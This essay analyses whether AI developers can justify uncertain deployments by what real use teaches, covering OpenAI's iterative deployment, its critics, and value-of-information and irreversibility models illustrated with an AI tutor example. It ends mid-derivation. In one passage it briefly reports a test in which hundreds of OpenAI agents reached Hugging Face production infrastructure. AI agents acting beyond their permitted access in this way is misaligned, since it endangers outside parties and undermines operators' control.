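# Justifying uncertain AI deployments by the information they generate

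## The argument for deploying in order to learn

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use, whether inside the company that built it, with selected users or with the public. Developers test their systems first, but tests leave some questions unanswered. A language model that behaves well in the laboratory will later be used by millions of people for purposes the testers did not anticipate. Some of its effects, such as changes in how students write essays or which jobs employers stop filling, appear only once many people use it. The deployer, meaning the company or agency that puts the system to use, therefore has to decide whether to deploy it while part of the risk is still unknown.

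A developer unsure of an AI system's risks can hold the system back until it knows more, or release it on the ground that only use will show what the risks are and that companies, regulators and the public will all make better decisions afterwards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adopted the second approach as a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases successive systems early and uses what happens to improve the next ones. The reasoning is often sensible, but it combines several separate claims, and one of them can be false while the rest are true.

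### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The risk of the system is uncertain.
2. Real use would reduce the uncertainty.
3. No cheaper source of evidence would do as well.
4. The findings would change later decisions.
5. The harm done meanwhile is smaller than the gain.

If all five hold, the deployer has a reason to go ahead even where the immediate benefits would not cover the risk.

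Hardly anyone disputes that the risk is uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to deploy. Doubt about whether a bridge will hold can be as much a reason to keep traffic off it as to send some across. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it strange to "embrace" serious doubt about safety by deploying anyway, especially when the deployment is irreversible.

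The argument depends more on its claims about evidence. Learning by deploying means finding out about harms only through real use, so that more use brings more evidence (economists call this "learning by doing"). Testing before deployment means finding out in a laboratory or a simulation, without exposing the public. Learning by waiting means finding out as time passes, whatever the scale of use. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that laboratory tests may detect the direct effects of AI but miss those that arise when people change their behaviour in response. Testers can measure how often a chatbot gets a date wrong, but they can't reproduce the way homework changes across a whole school system.

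The claim is much weaker for other harms. A handful of testers can find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it in private, and it would be perverse to release the model to the public to learn the same thing. Real use may therefore be the only good source of evidence on one harm and a terrible source on another, even for the same system. A deployer that relies on this premise should name the harm it has in mind. When it compares sources of evidence, it should also count the damage done in gathering that evidence, since a laboratory test that costs more money may still be far better overall.

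The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing evidence instead of before. If a company would expand its release whatever its logs showed, the logs would have no value in this sense. Mowshowitz goes further, approving of iterative deployment only if the company uses it partly to work out when to stop. That condition is a little too strong, since a finding that leads a company to repair a filter also changes a decision. Still, stopping is the most important decision when the possible harm is serious.

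"Later decisions" is also ambiguous. A government might let some schools use a chatbot in order to decide whether more schools should have the same one. OpenAI has the more ambitious aim of learning from the current system how to make the *next* one safe. This only works if the next system resembles the current one in the respects that matter. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI partly concedes the point in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), where it describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for future ones.

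The last premise weighs what is learned against the possible harm, and it fails if that harm is large enough, however much is learned. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, argues in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that scientific honour does not oblige anybody to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. OpenAI accepts the principle but not the estimate of the danger. It says that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might deploy the model only into constrained environments, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools that the model has developed instead of the model itself.

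### Benefits now, and time to adapt

OpenAI gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. These are separate arguments, and each can succeed even if the others fail.

The simplest argument for deploying a system is that its benefits exceed its expected harm. If they do, the deployer doesn't also need to justify the release by what it will learn. That further justification is needed only when the benefits fall short, or when the deployer wants to release the system faster or more widely than the benefits warrant. One way to tell which justification a company relies on is to ask whether it would still release the system if it expected to learn nothing. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI would. He regards iterative deployment as primarily a business case, the same as every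 other company's, which the safety case supports for now "essentially" by coincidence. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety case false, but it makes the release poor evidence that anyone found the safety case convincing.

The adaptation argument is more interesting because it can hold even when nobody learns anything new about the system's risks. A developer that already knew every harm its models could do would still have a reason to release a weaker model this year and a stronger one next year, because the first release would warn society and give it time to adapt. Teachers could redesign their exams, banks could stop relying on voices to identify callers, and legislatures could pass laws.

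The two arguments can support different releases. A small trial under close observation may be ideal for learning, and a deployer can learn a great deal from a system that runs only inside the company. But such a trial is nearly useless for adaptation, because the people who need to prepare never see it. They need broad, visible releases, in steps small enough for them to keep up.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the steps are small enough for society to adjust. OpenAI describes progress as "continuous", but it also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s. The MIRI essay argues that progress can follow a smooth and predictable curve and still go far too fast for anyone to adjust. Releases can also speed up progress. In Mowshowitz's account, ChatGPT set off interest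 and spending across the industry. If he is right, a release that was supposed to give society time to adjust also reduced the time available.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Both arguments involve a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not understand what it will do. By the time they understand, it has become part of industries, habits and laws, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

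In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for early intervention because, by the time anyone properly understands the real-world effects of AI systems, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good at the start, when officials know least, and the case for closures can weaken even as the information improves.

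Supporters of deployment also appeal to irreversibility. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans grants that the unintended consequences of AI may be hard to reverse. He concludes that society should run more small-scale experiments, rather than pause development, to find the harms while it can still limit the damage.

Both can appeal to it because the dilemma has two ways out. One is to learn sooner, by trying the technology early and on a small scale. The other is to stay in control for longer, by keeping the technology easy to change until more is known. Collingridge leaned towards the second. He distrusted forecasts and wanted decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a related argument about AI. They start from the same choice between acting too early, on incomplete information, and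 acting too late. They conclude that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

The dilemma does not establish how quickly people learn from using a technology compared with how quickly it becomes entrenched. Both sides use schools as an example. Gans argues that laboratory testing is not enough because generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, or might open up new and personal ways of learning, and only real classrooms will show what happens over time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use schools to illustrate a deployment that may be impossible to reverse even after it has clearly harmed learning. They could both be right, in which case schools would learn the effects of AI only when it was too late to do much about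 them, unless the first trials were small enough to abandon.

### How the doctrine grew, and who disputes it

OpenAI has released models in steps since at least 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company credited real-world use with improving its policies against misuse and argued that society must have time to "update and adjust".

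OpenAI's 2025 statement added a theory of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks) will arrive. The company wrote that it had once imagined AGI as a sudden leap, which it could prepare for only by treating weak systems with outsized caution. It now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, each system prepares the company for the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

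Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected within days, in March 2025. He praised most of the statement but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2, a release he had helped to plan. OpenAI had attributed its caution in 2019 to the sudden-leap theory. Brundage replied that the theory had played no part, and that the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends. Nolan reports that Brundage felt the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

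The burden of proof matters a great deal because the premises are so hard to establish. Deep uncertainty counts against release if the deployer has to show that the harm done meanwhile will be smaller than the gain, but in favour of it if the critic has to show that the harm will be larger. Brundage was giving his impression of a tone ("it feels as if"), and OpenAI writes elsewhere in the statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which doesn't fit the attitude he describes. Still, when a company attributes its past caution to a theory it has abandoned, it invites people to expect less caution in future. The MIRI essay goes further, comparing OpenAI's use of uncertainty to old tobacco and oil advertisements that pointed to gaps in the science as a reason to carry on.

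Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, given proper precautions. But he expects abrupt changes between models, after which the old safety measures will stop working or no longer match the new threats. A company that relied on past experience would then respond too late.

Gans argues for faster adoption where harms show only in real use, because people can't learn about those harms by waiting and will discover them sooner with wider use. But when adoption is hard to reverse, he says, a society that starts out optimistic has reason to hold back.

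Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption because they assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, however many sectors use the technology. Under that assumption, slower adoption loses no information. They acknowledge that early adoption might itself produce information, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but leave that question to later work.

The two economic papers differ less on caution than on where evidence comes from. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, points out that the case for a pause assumes something will be learned during it. A government that halts a technology in order to study it, but funds no studies, gives up the technology's benefits during the pause without getting the information that was meant to justify it.

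By autumn 2026 the dispute had moved back inside OpenAI. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI development should move as quickly as confidence in safety allows, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. That principle does not specify how much of the confidence may come from deployment. In October David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing, "The time for trial and error is over." He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

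Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* attributes to Robinson the claim that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". He objects because he thinks these failures are becoming too dangerous to serve as lessons, not because companies learn nothing from them. But one of his examples is a swarm of OpenAI's agents. In the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents reached production infrastructure during a cybersecurity test, before any public release. Testing a sufficiently capable system can therefore put outsiders at risk too, which weakens the contrast between safe testing and risky use.

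### What a deployment has to satisfy

None of these disputes has a general answer, because the premises can hold for one system and fail for another. They do turn into conditions that anyone can put to a particular deployment:

1. The information must be worth more than it costs, counting harm as a cost.
2. The deployer must be able to undo what it has done. A deployment is irreversible when nobody can withdraw its use or its harm after finding it harmful.
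3. Harm must be visible when it occurs. Otherwise a quiet first year proves very little.
4. Exposure should rise through a staged rollout, in which the deployer adds people or uses in steps and makes a decision between steps. It also needs a stop rule: a result, named in advance, that halts or reverses the rollout.
5. Releases of AI models must in fact reveal things that testing missed.
6. The findings must change what somebody does next.
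7. The findings must reach regulators, rivals and the public as well as the deployer, which sees the logs first. This is shared learning.
8. Whoever sets the pace must take account of harm that falls on other people. A company that collects the gains and bears only part of the damage will tend to go too fast.
9. The deployer must deal fairly with the people it exposes, many of whom never agreed to take part in an experiment.

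## How to calculate what a deployment would teach

The first condition, that the information must be worth more than what is given up to get it, is the easiest to quantify. In the 1950s and 1960s, Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard developed ways to calculate the value of information, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* still starts from their definitions. The method compares two situations. In the first, the decision-maker picks the action with the best expected result given what she knows now. In the second, she sees the evidence before choosing, so she picks the best action for each possible finding, and the analyst averages the expected results, weighted by the probability of each finding. The value of the information is this average minus the expected result in the first situation.

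Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a teaching slide, adds that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, since she can always ignore it. Information is worthless if, and only if, no possible finding would lead to a different choice. Evidence that ends up confirming a plan may therefore still have been worth gathering, because it could have come out the other way.

For example, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) estimates that halving a population's fine-particle pollution from transport would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Suppose a city will adopt the policy if it expects to prevent more than 100. The whole range is above that threshold, so more research would be very unlikely to change the decision and would be worth almost nothing. If the threshold were 400, the same research might be worth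 a great deal because it could change the decision, even though the uncertainty about strokes is the same.

Jackson and colleagues recommend a study only if its expected value exceeds its cost. No study can be worth more than removing all doubt would be. When the study is a deployment, its cost includes the harm done while it runs.

### Gans's two periods

Gans builds this reasoning into a small model of AI adoption. A planner, meaning an imaginary official who counts everybody's gains and losses, chooses how widely to deploy a system in each of two periods. The model needs five quantities:

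- x is the scale of deployment, from 0 (nobody uses the system) to 1 (everybody does).
- b is the benefit per period at full scale.
- d is the harm per period at full scale, if the system is harmful at all. It is larger than b, so nobody would keep a system that they knew to be harmful.
- μ is the probability, judged in advance, that the system is harmful.
- δ is the discount factor, the weight of a gain in the second period relative to the same gain now.

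If the system is harmful, the chance of detecting the harm in the first period equals x. Full deployment reveals it for certain, and deployment to a tenth of users reveals it one time in ten. There are no false alarms. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) calls this "active" learning, in contrast with the learning by waiting that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Gans first assumes that deployment is reversible, so that a planner who finds harm can set the scale back to zero and stop it. (The next section drops that assumption.)

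Suppose the system is an AI tutor for a country's schools, with b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.3. A planner who expects to learn nothing should not deploy it, because full deployment brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, an expected net loss of 0.5 in every period.

Now suppose she learns after one period of full deployment whether the tutor is harmful. With probability 0.3 it is, so she withdraws it and gets nothing in the second period. With probability 0.7 it is safe, so she keeps it and gains 1. Seen from the start, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which decision theory calls the value of the information. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.5 in the first period, so the whole plan is worth −0.5 + 0.63 = +0.13 and she should deploy the tutor everywhere.

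How likely can harm be before the plan stops paying? Its total value must be positive:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

Solving for μ gives:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With these numbers the bound is 1.9 / 5.9, so the planner can tolerate a probability of harm of up to about 32%. A planner who could not learn would tolerate only up to b/d, or 20%.

The 2024 draft of the paper mistakenly prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the bound to 0.46. The payoff Gans gives just before the bound, which matches the one above, leads to a plus sign. At μ = 0.4, which the printed bound would allow, the plan loses 1 in the first period and recovers only 0.54 in expectation. Gans's qualitative result still holds with the plus sign, because the correct bound is above b/d whenever d is larger than b, as the model assumes. The abstract of the version Gans published in *Economic Policy* in 2025 states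 the same conclusions as the draft's abstract.

### What the small profit depends on

A gain of 0.13 is small, and it depends on numbers that nobody knows. If μ is 0.35 instead of 0.30, the plan loses about 0.17. Jackson and colleagues could take their probabilities partly from published research on pollution and stroke. But for a new AI system, the probability of harm is mostly somebody's judgement, often that of the company that wants to deploy it, and nobody can reliably tell a 30% chance from a 35% one.

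The length of the second period matters just as much. If a new model replaces the tutor halfway through that period, and what the planner learned about the old one doesn't carry over, the second period adds 0.315 and the plan loses money. If the tutor instead stays in use for two further periods, learning adds about 1.2 and the plan is comfortably worthwhile. Health economists face the same issue when they multiply a study's value per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future. Jackson and colleagues warn that this number is uncertain. Because AI developers replace their models quickly, the value of what a deployment teaches depends heavily on whether the lessons carry over to the next model.

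The model also implies, strangely, that a small chance of catastrophe makes a better case for deploying in order to learn than a large chance of moderate harm with the same expected harm. If the expected harm is still 1.5 but comes from a 1% chance of a harm of 150, the first period still loses 0.5. The second is now worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, because the tutor will almost certainly turn out to be safe. The plan's value therefore triples, to 0.39.

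That looks backwards. The model reaches this result because it assumes society can suffer one full period of the worst case and then carry on as before, and because it is risk-neutral, treating a 1% chance of losing 150 as no worse than a certain loss of 1.5. Gans mostly has other harms in mind, such as job automation, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he compares to the harms of earlier information technology. The model suits such harms, which society can absorb and then stop, but it shouldn't count as an argument for risking a disaster.

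The planner can also make the tutor less harmful instead of finding out how harmful it is. If safeguards cut d from 5 to 3, the first period alone is worth +0.1, so she can justify deployment without counting what it would teach her. The information is then worth a little less, since there is less harm to avoid. Gans treats spending on safeguards and accelerated deployment as substitutes because the more a planner invests in limiting harm, the less she needs to learn.

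### How small a pilot can be

In Gans's model, it is a waste of effort to respond to a thin margin by trying the tutor in a few schools first.

Take a pilot in a tenth of schools. If it reveals harm, the planner keeps the tutor out. If it reveals nothing, she should become a little more confident, and Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) gives the amount:

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)] = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 0.28

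But she will deploy the tutor in the second period only if the probability of harm is below 0.2, so she won't deploy it even after a quiet pilot. Because no finding changes her decision, the information has no value, and the pilot leaves her 0.05 worse off.

For silence to bring the probability down to 0.2, the pilot must cover at least 42% of schools. Even then it doesn't pay straight away:

| Share of schools in the pilot | First-period result | Probability of harm if none appears | Expected second-period gain | Total |
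|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| 75% | −0.375 | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.015 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | +0.13 |

Between 42% and about 78%, the planner would act on what she learned, but the information would be worth less than the loss from deploying to get it. That loss and the chance of detection both rise in proportion to the scale of the deployment, so the best choice is always either not to deploy or to deploy at full scale.

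This fits poorly with the small-scale experiments that Gans recommends in his Project Syndicate essay, though there he is considering effects that are hard to reverse, which this version of the model leaves out. The conflict comes mostly from the assumption that a pilot in a tenth of schools has a one-in-ten chance of detecting harm. Gans adopts it for simplicity, but it is much too pessimistic for a tutor. A tenth of a country's schools may hold hundreds of thousands of pupils. If the ministry picks those schools at random and compares their exam results with everyone else's, it might well notice a harm that scattered complaints from the whole country would miss.

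Suppose a pilot in a tenth of schools detects harm with some probability p, which depends on how closely the ministry looks. The 42% threshold now applies to p, and the scale affects only the expected loss from running the pilot. The pilot is worth running once p passes 46%, and it is better than full deployment once p passes 58%. At p = 80% it is worth 0.36, nearly three times as much as putting the tutor in every school. Gans notes that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model beta testing at a scale that can be as close to zero as the developer likes. When discussing deployments that are hard to reverse, he also suggests that a planner with more than two periods might start small and build up confidence over several rounds.

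Monitoring can also show sooner whether the tutor is harmful. The planner in the model withdraws a harmful tutor only at the end of the period. If she could detect the harm and withdraw the tutor a quarter of the way through, full deployment would be worth 1.03 instead of 0.13, and even the first period would have a positive expected value. For reversible harms, a deployer may therefore gain far more from better measurement than from more users.

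The model is too optimistic about full deployment, which it assumes resolves all doubt within one period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by deploying and learning by waiting together, and allows for side effects that become visible only after enough people have used the technology and enough time has passed. New evidence may also change the meaning of old evidence, such as when a rise in marks during a tutor's first year turns out to have come from pupils who could no longer work unaided. In the example, full deployment is worthwhile only if it would detect at least 88% of real harm by the end of the first period. A tutor whose damage takes five years to appear would fail that test at any scale. A later section covers the statistics of how much a period without observed harm proves about rare or slow harms.

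### When testing first is better

So far the planner has chosen between deploying the tutor and leaving it alone. She could also keep it out of schools for one period and test it. Call the share of real harms that the tests would find λ. If they find harm, she never deploys. If they find none, she deploys in the second period. The tutor is then safe with probability 0.7 and brings a gain of 1. With probability 0.3(1 − λ) it is harmful and the tests have missed it, which brings a net loss of 4. Testing first is therefore worth:

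0.9 × [0.7 − 1.2(1 − λ)]

Perfect tests would be worth 0.63, because they would give the planner all the information that full deployment does without exposing any pupils, though with a delay of one period. Tests that find half of all harms are worth 0.09, less than the 0.13 from deploying at once. The two plans are worth the same when λ is about 54%. Below 42%, the tests are no use on their own, because the planner would still keep the tutor out even if they found no harm. These figures assume testing is free. If it costs 0.1, it has to find 63% of harms before it beats immediate deployment.

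The planner can use the 54% line to decide whether to *wait* for tests that take a whole period, but not whether to test at all. Many tests of a language model take days, so she can run them before the first school opens its account. If these quick tests find only a fifth of real harms, deploying after a clean result is worth 0.37, compared with 0.13 for deploying untested. Each further tenth of harms she catches beforehand adds 0.12. The fact that laboratory tests miss most of what matters is therefore not a reason to skip them.

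Gans says that laboratory results carry over to the real world when the process under study is the same in both settings. This condition holds well enough for drugs, building materials and most physical products, and he expects the existing rules on pre-market testing to cover AI used in those fields. It holds much less well where people change their behaviour, because they do so in different ways and also respond to one another. The effect after everyone has adjusted may be very different from the effect on the first user. In his example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour broadly once a platform adopts it. The summary by Economic Policy also mentions the harm from misinformation and the question of whether AI will replace workers.

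The argument is convincing for harms of this kind, because a laboratory cannot reproduce a labour market. But Gans does not estimate λ for any harm, and he says his model cannot carefully rank the two ways of learning. He also thinks governments could usefully pursue better laboratory tests, since these may be the cheapest way to learn.

His social media example also supports the other side. In his Project Syndicate essay, he mentions the widespread concern that social media harms children's mental health, and grants that regulators have no simple remedy because the platforms are everywhere. Real use did bring the concern to light, but only after the planner in his model would have needed to act. The comparison therefore depends on both λ and whether deployment would reveal the harm while withdrawal is still possible. The harms that laboratory tests miss because they depend on whole societies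 adjusting are often also the slowest to appear in real use.

### A firm's reasons to pilot

A single firm considering an AI system faces a choice similar to that of Gans's planner, who decides for everyone, but small pilots do much better in the firm's case. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, treats the firm's choice as a real options problem. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and it has value because the holder can decline if things go badly.

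The firm in his model doesn't know how good AI will be next year. It can deploy now, which earns money immediately but commits it to a system that may soon be outdated. It can wait and see. Or it can pay for a limited pilot, which earns nothing but builds skills in preparing data, judging the system's output and training staff that will make a later deployment more profitable.

If next year's AI becomes more uncertain but the average outcome stays the same, the value of deploying today doesn't change, because in the model a very good year and a very bad one cancel out. The values of waiting and of piloting both rise, because the firm can deploy in the good case and decline to in the bad one. More uncertainty can therefore lead a firm to experiment more and commit less. Faster expected progress can have the same effect if a system installed today would benefit little from it.

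One of Tewari's numerical cases shows the size of the effect. Where the installed system would capture a fifth of next year's improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the firm can build its system so that it captures four-fifths of the improvement, immediate deployment rises to 0.358 and wins easily. (These figures use different units from the tutor example, and Tewari chose them to illustrate the model, not to estimate any real firm's returns.)

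His conclusion seems to contradict the one from the school example, where the planner had to deploy everywhere or not at all. The difference comes from their assumptions about learning. Gans ties learning to scale, so a small pilot teaches little, while Tewari assumes a pilot provides a fixed amount of learning at a fixed cost, whatever its scale. Each assumption is plausible for different lessons. A firm can learn from a pilot with twenty employees that its records are too messy for an AI system to use, but not what happens to wages in its industry.

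Tewari's result also has little bearing on safety, because his uncertainty is about how fast AI will improve, and the firm in his model doesn't count harm to outsiders. He assumes that the firm knows in advance how much the pilot will teach it. He lists this as a limitation, since real pilots may also reveal that a project isn't viable. The paper is purely theoretical, and Tewari discloses that he works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

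Tewari's condition for calling something a pilot does carry over. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected gain to the later decision exceeds the pilot's cost, so the number of users and the polish of the demonstration don't matter in themselves. Tewari asks firms to say beforehand which observable result would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot. He warns that without an answer, a pilot can become a recurring expense.

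## When a deployment cannot be undone

The case for putting the AI tutor into every school depended on being able to remove it later. At a 30% probability of harm, the planner expected to lose 0.5 in the first period, and to recover that loss only because she could withdraw a harmful tutor before the second. If schools can't give up the tutor, she learns the same facts but can't act on them.

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate the value of keeping a choice open when one of the options cannot be undone. They were writing about wild land and motorways, but the calculation also applies to AI deployments.

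### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both found that a planner who uses only today's average estimates, as if nobody will ever learn more, chooses the irreversible option too often, even if she isn't averse to risk. Leaving the land alone has extra value because information may arrive before she has to choose. Economists call this the quasi-option value. The OECD notes that it requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

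Suppose the tutor has a 15% probability of being harmful, schools that adopt it can never stop using it, and conclusive evidence will arrive after one period whether or not any school uses it. Full deployment brings an expected gain of 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.25 per period. Deploying now is worth 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475, and deploying one period later is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so a planner who ignores the evidence deploys now. But if she waits for the evidence, she can deploy the tutor only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The quasi-option value is the amount the evidence adds to the value of waiting, 0.765 − 0.225 = 0.54, which is enough here to reverse the decision.

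A positive quasi-option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. At a 10% probability of harm, the quasi-option value is 0.36, but deploying now is worth 0.95 and waiting only 0.81. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to clear up this point. The economist Freeman had disputed that the value was always positive, and they replied that he had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting, which can easily be negative. They also warned against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit. In the earlier example, a planner who has compared 0.475 for deploying now with 0.765 for waiting has already counted it, so adding 0.54 to the case for waiting would count it twice.

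Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, considered whether to develop land in a remote part of Mexico where a wild grass grows. Breeders hoped to use the grass to produce a perennial corn. In the paper's partly hypothetical figures, developing the land would bring $3.1 billion in future benefits and preserving it only $0.76 billion, yet the option value was still $328 million. A planner should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop it for any immediate advantage.

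These results depend on simple assumptions, such as benefits that rise in proportion to the area developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### When acting produces the evidence

Arrow and Fisher assumed that evidence about a forest's value would arrive while the forest was still standing, and their case for not cutting it down yet depends on that assumption.

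Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out in 1984 that development is sometimes the only source of the evidence. Fisher and Hanemann agreed, and thought it was clear without algebra that this strengthens the case for *some* development. In their example, a company can't tell whether the rock off the Californian coast holds commercial quantities of oil without drilling exploratory wells.

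Fisher and Hanemann doubted that development produces the evidence in many environmental decisions. Biologists discover a plant's medicinal uses by studying it, not by bulldozing its habitat. Where development does produce the evidence, Fisher and Hanemann asked how much development is needed. Freeman had assumed that even the smallest amount would reveal everything. If so, the evidence to be gained is a good reason to drill one exploratory well, but not to develop an oilfield.

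That distinction matters for AI because companies tend to defend large releases with an argument that might support only a small one.

### A tutor that schools cannot give up

In Gans's model a planner learns more by deploying more. When deployment is irreversible, that also leaves more schools stuck with a harmful tutor. If she puts the tutor in a share x of schools, they keep it whatever happens. If harm appears, she can refuse to expand but can't go below x. If none appears, she may extend the tutor to every school. Provided a quiet first period would persuade her to expand, the plan is worth:

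x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d] − δμx²(d − b)

The first part is the first-period result, and the middle part is the second-period result if no harm appears. The last part, which is new, is the loss from schools that must keep using a tutor everyone knows is harmful. If a period without harm would not persuade her, the same x schools keep the tutor for both periods, and the plan is worth (1 + δ)x(b − μd).

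| Share of schools in the first period | Value if μ = 0.30 | Value if μ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (and never deploying later) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 20% | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| 44% | −0.40 | +0.06 |
| 75% | −0.62 | −0.02 |
| 100% | −0.95 | −0.19 |

At the original 30% probability of harm, full deployment is worth −0.95 instead of +0.13, and no smaller deployment is better than none. At 22%, the planner does best by deploying the tutor in about 44% of schools. A much smaller pilot would miss too much harm, and a much larger one would leave too many pupils with a harmful tutor that schools can't withdraw. Even this best plan is worth only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for deploying the tutor everywhere if schools could withdraw it.

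Gans's 2024 draft suggests that partial deployment is worthwhile up to a probability of about 27%. This bound is too high because it ensures only that the planner would want to expand after a quiet first period, not that the whole plan is better than leaving the tutor alone. At 25%, for example, she would expand after a quiet pilot in 36% of schools, yet the plan as a whole loses 0.11. Including the missing comparison lowers the limit to about 23%.

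A more optimistic planner should also hold back. If the probability of harm is 15% and she can learn nothing, she would deploy everywhere, for a gain of 0.475. If she can learn by deploying, she does slightly better (0.51) by starting with 73% of schools, because she can spare the other 27% if the deployment proves harmful. She should deploy everywhere at once only if the probability of harm is below about 12%.

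Gans summarises the effect of learning in a table that compares each planner with one who cannot learn. An "optimistic" planner would deploy even without the ability to learn, which in the school example means a probability of harm below 20%.

| Source of evidence | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Deploy faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
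| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The "faster if pessimistic" entry matters most to supporters of early release, because it means that a planner who thinks an irreversible system is a bad bet may still have reason to deploy some of it to learn more. With the tutor's numbers, this applies only to probabilities between 20% and 23%. Above 23%, she should not deploy any of it. Few people could confidently place an unfamiliar AI system within a range three points wide.

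Testing first compares much better with immediate deployment when schools can't withdraw the tutor. A planner who keeps the tutor out of schools during the tests has nothing to undo, so the value of testing doesn't change. At a 30% probability of harm, tests that find half of all harms are still worth 0.09. That was less than the value of deploying at once when schools could withdraw the tutor, but it is now more than the value of any immediate deployment in the table. At 22%, tests that find only a fifth of harms are worth 0.07, slightly more than the best irreversible rollout.

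A small pilot can also be worth running when it can't be undone, if it is monitored closely enough. The pilot in the previous section, which covered a tenth of schools and had an 80% chance of detecting harm, was worth 0.36 when schools could withdraw the tutor. If they can't, it is still worth 0.28, because only a tenth of schools are stuck with the tutor if it turns out to be harmful. Good measurement on a small scale is therefore worth even more relative to wide release when deployment is irreversible.

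Real cases usually fall between Gans's two extremes, with some chance that schools will be unable to give up a harmful tutor. At a 30% probability of harm, full deployment is worth 0.13 minus 1.08 times that chance, so its value is negative once the chance of being stuck exceeds 12%. Each ten percentage points that the ministry can take off that chance are worth 0.108, almost as much as the original plan. Keeping the old textbooks and enough teachers who can work without the tutor could be the most valuable part of the rollout, because it makes the tutor easier to give up.

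### Why a faster technology might deserve slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman build partial irreversibility into a model of the whole economy. Many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

Society becomes more confident as time passes quietly. If r is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, supposing that one is coming at all, the probability μ changes over time according to:

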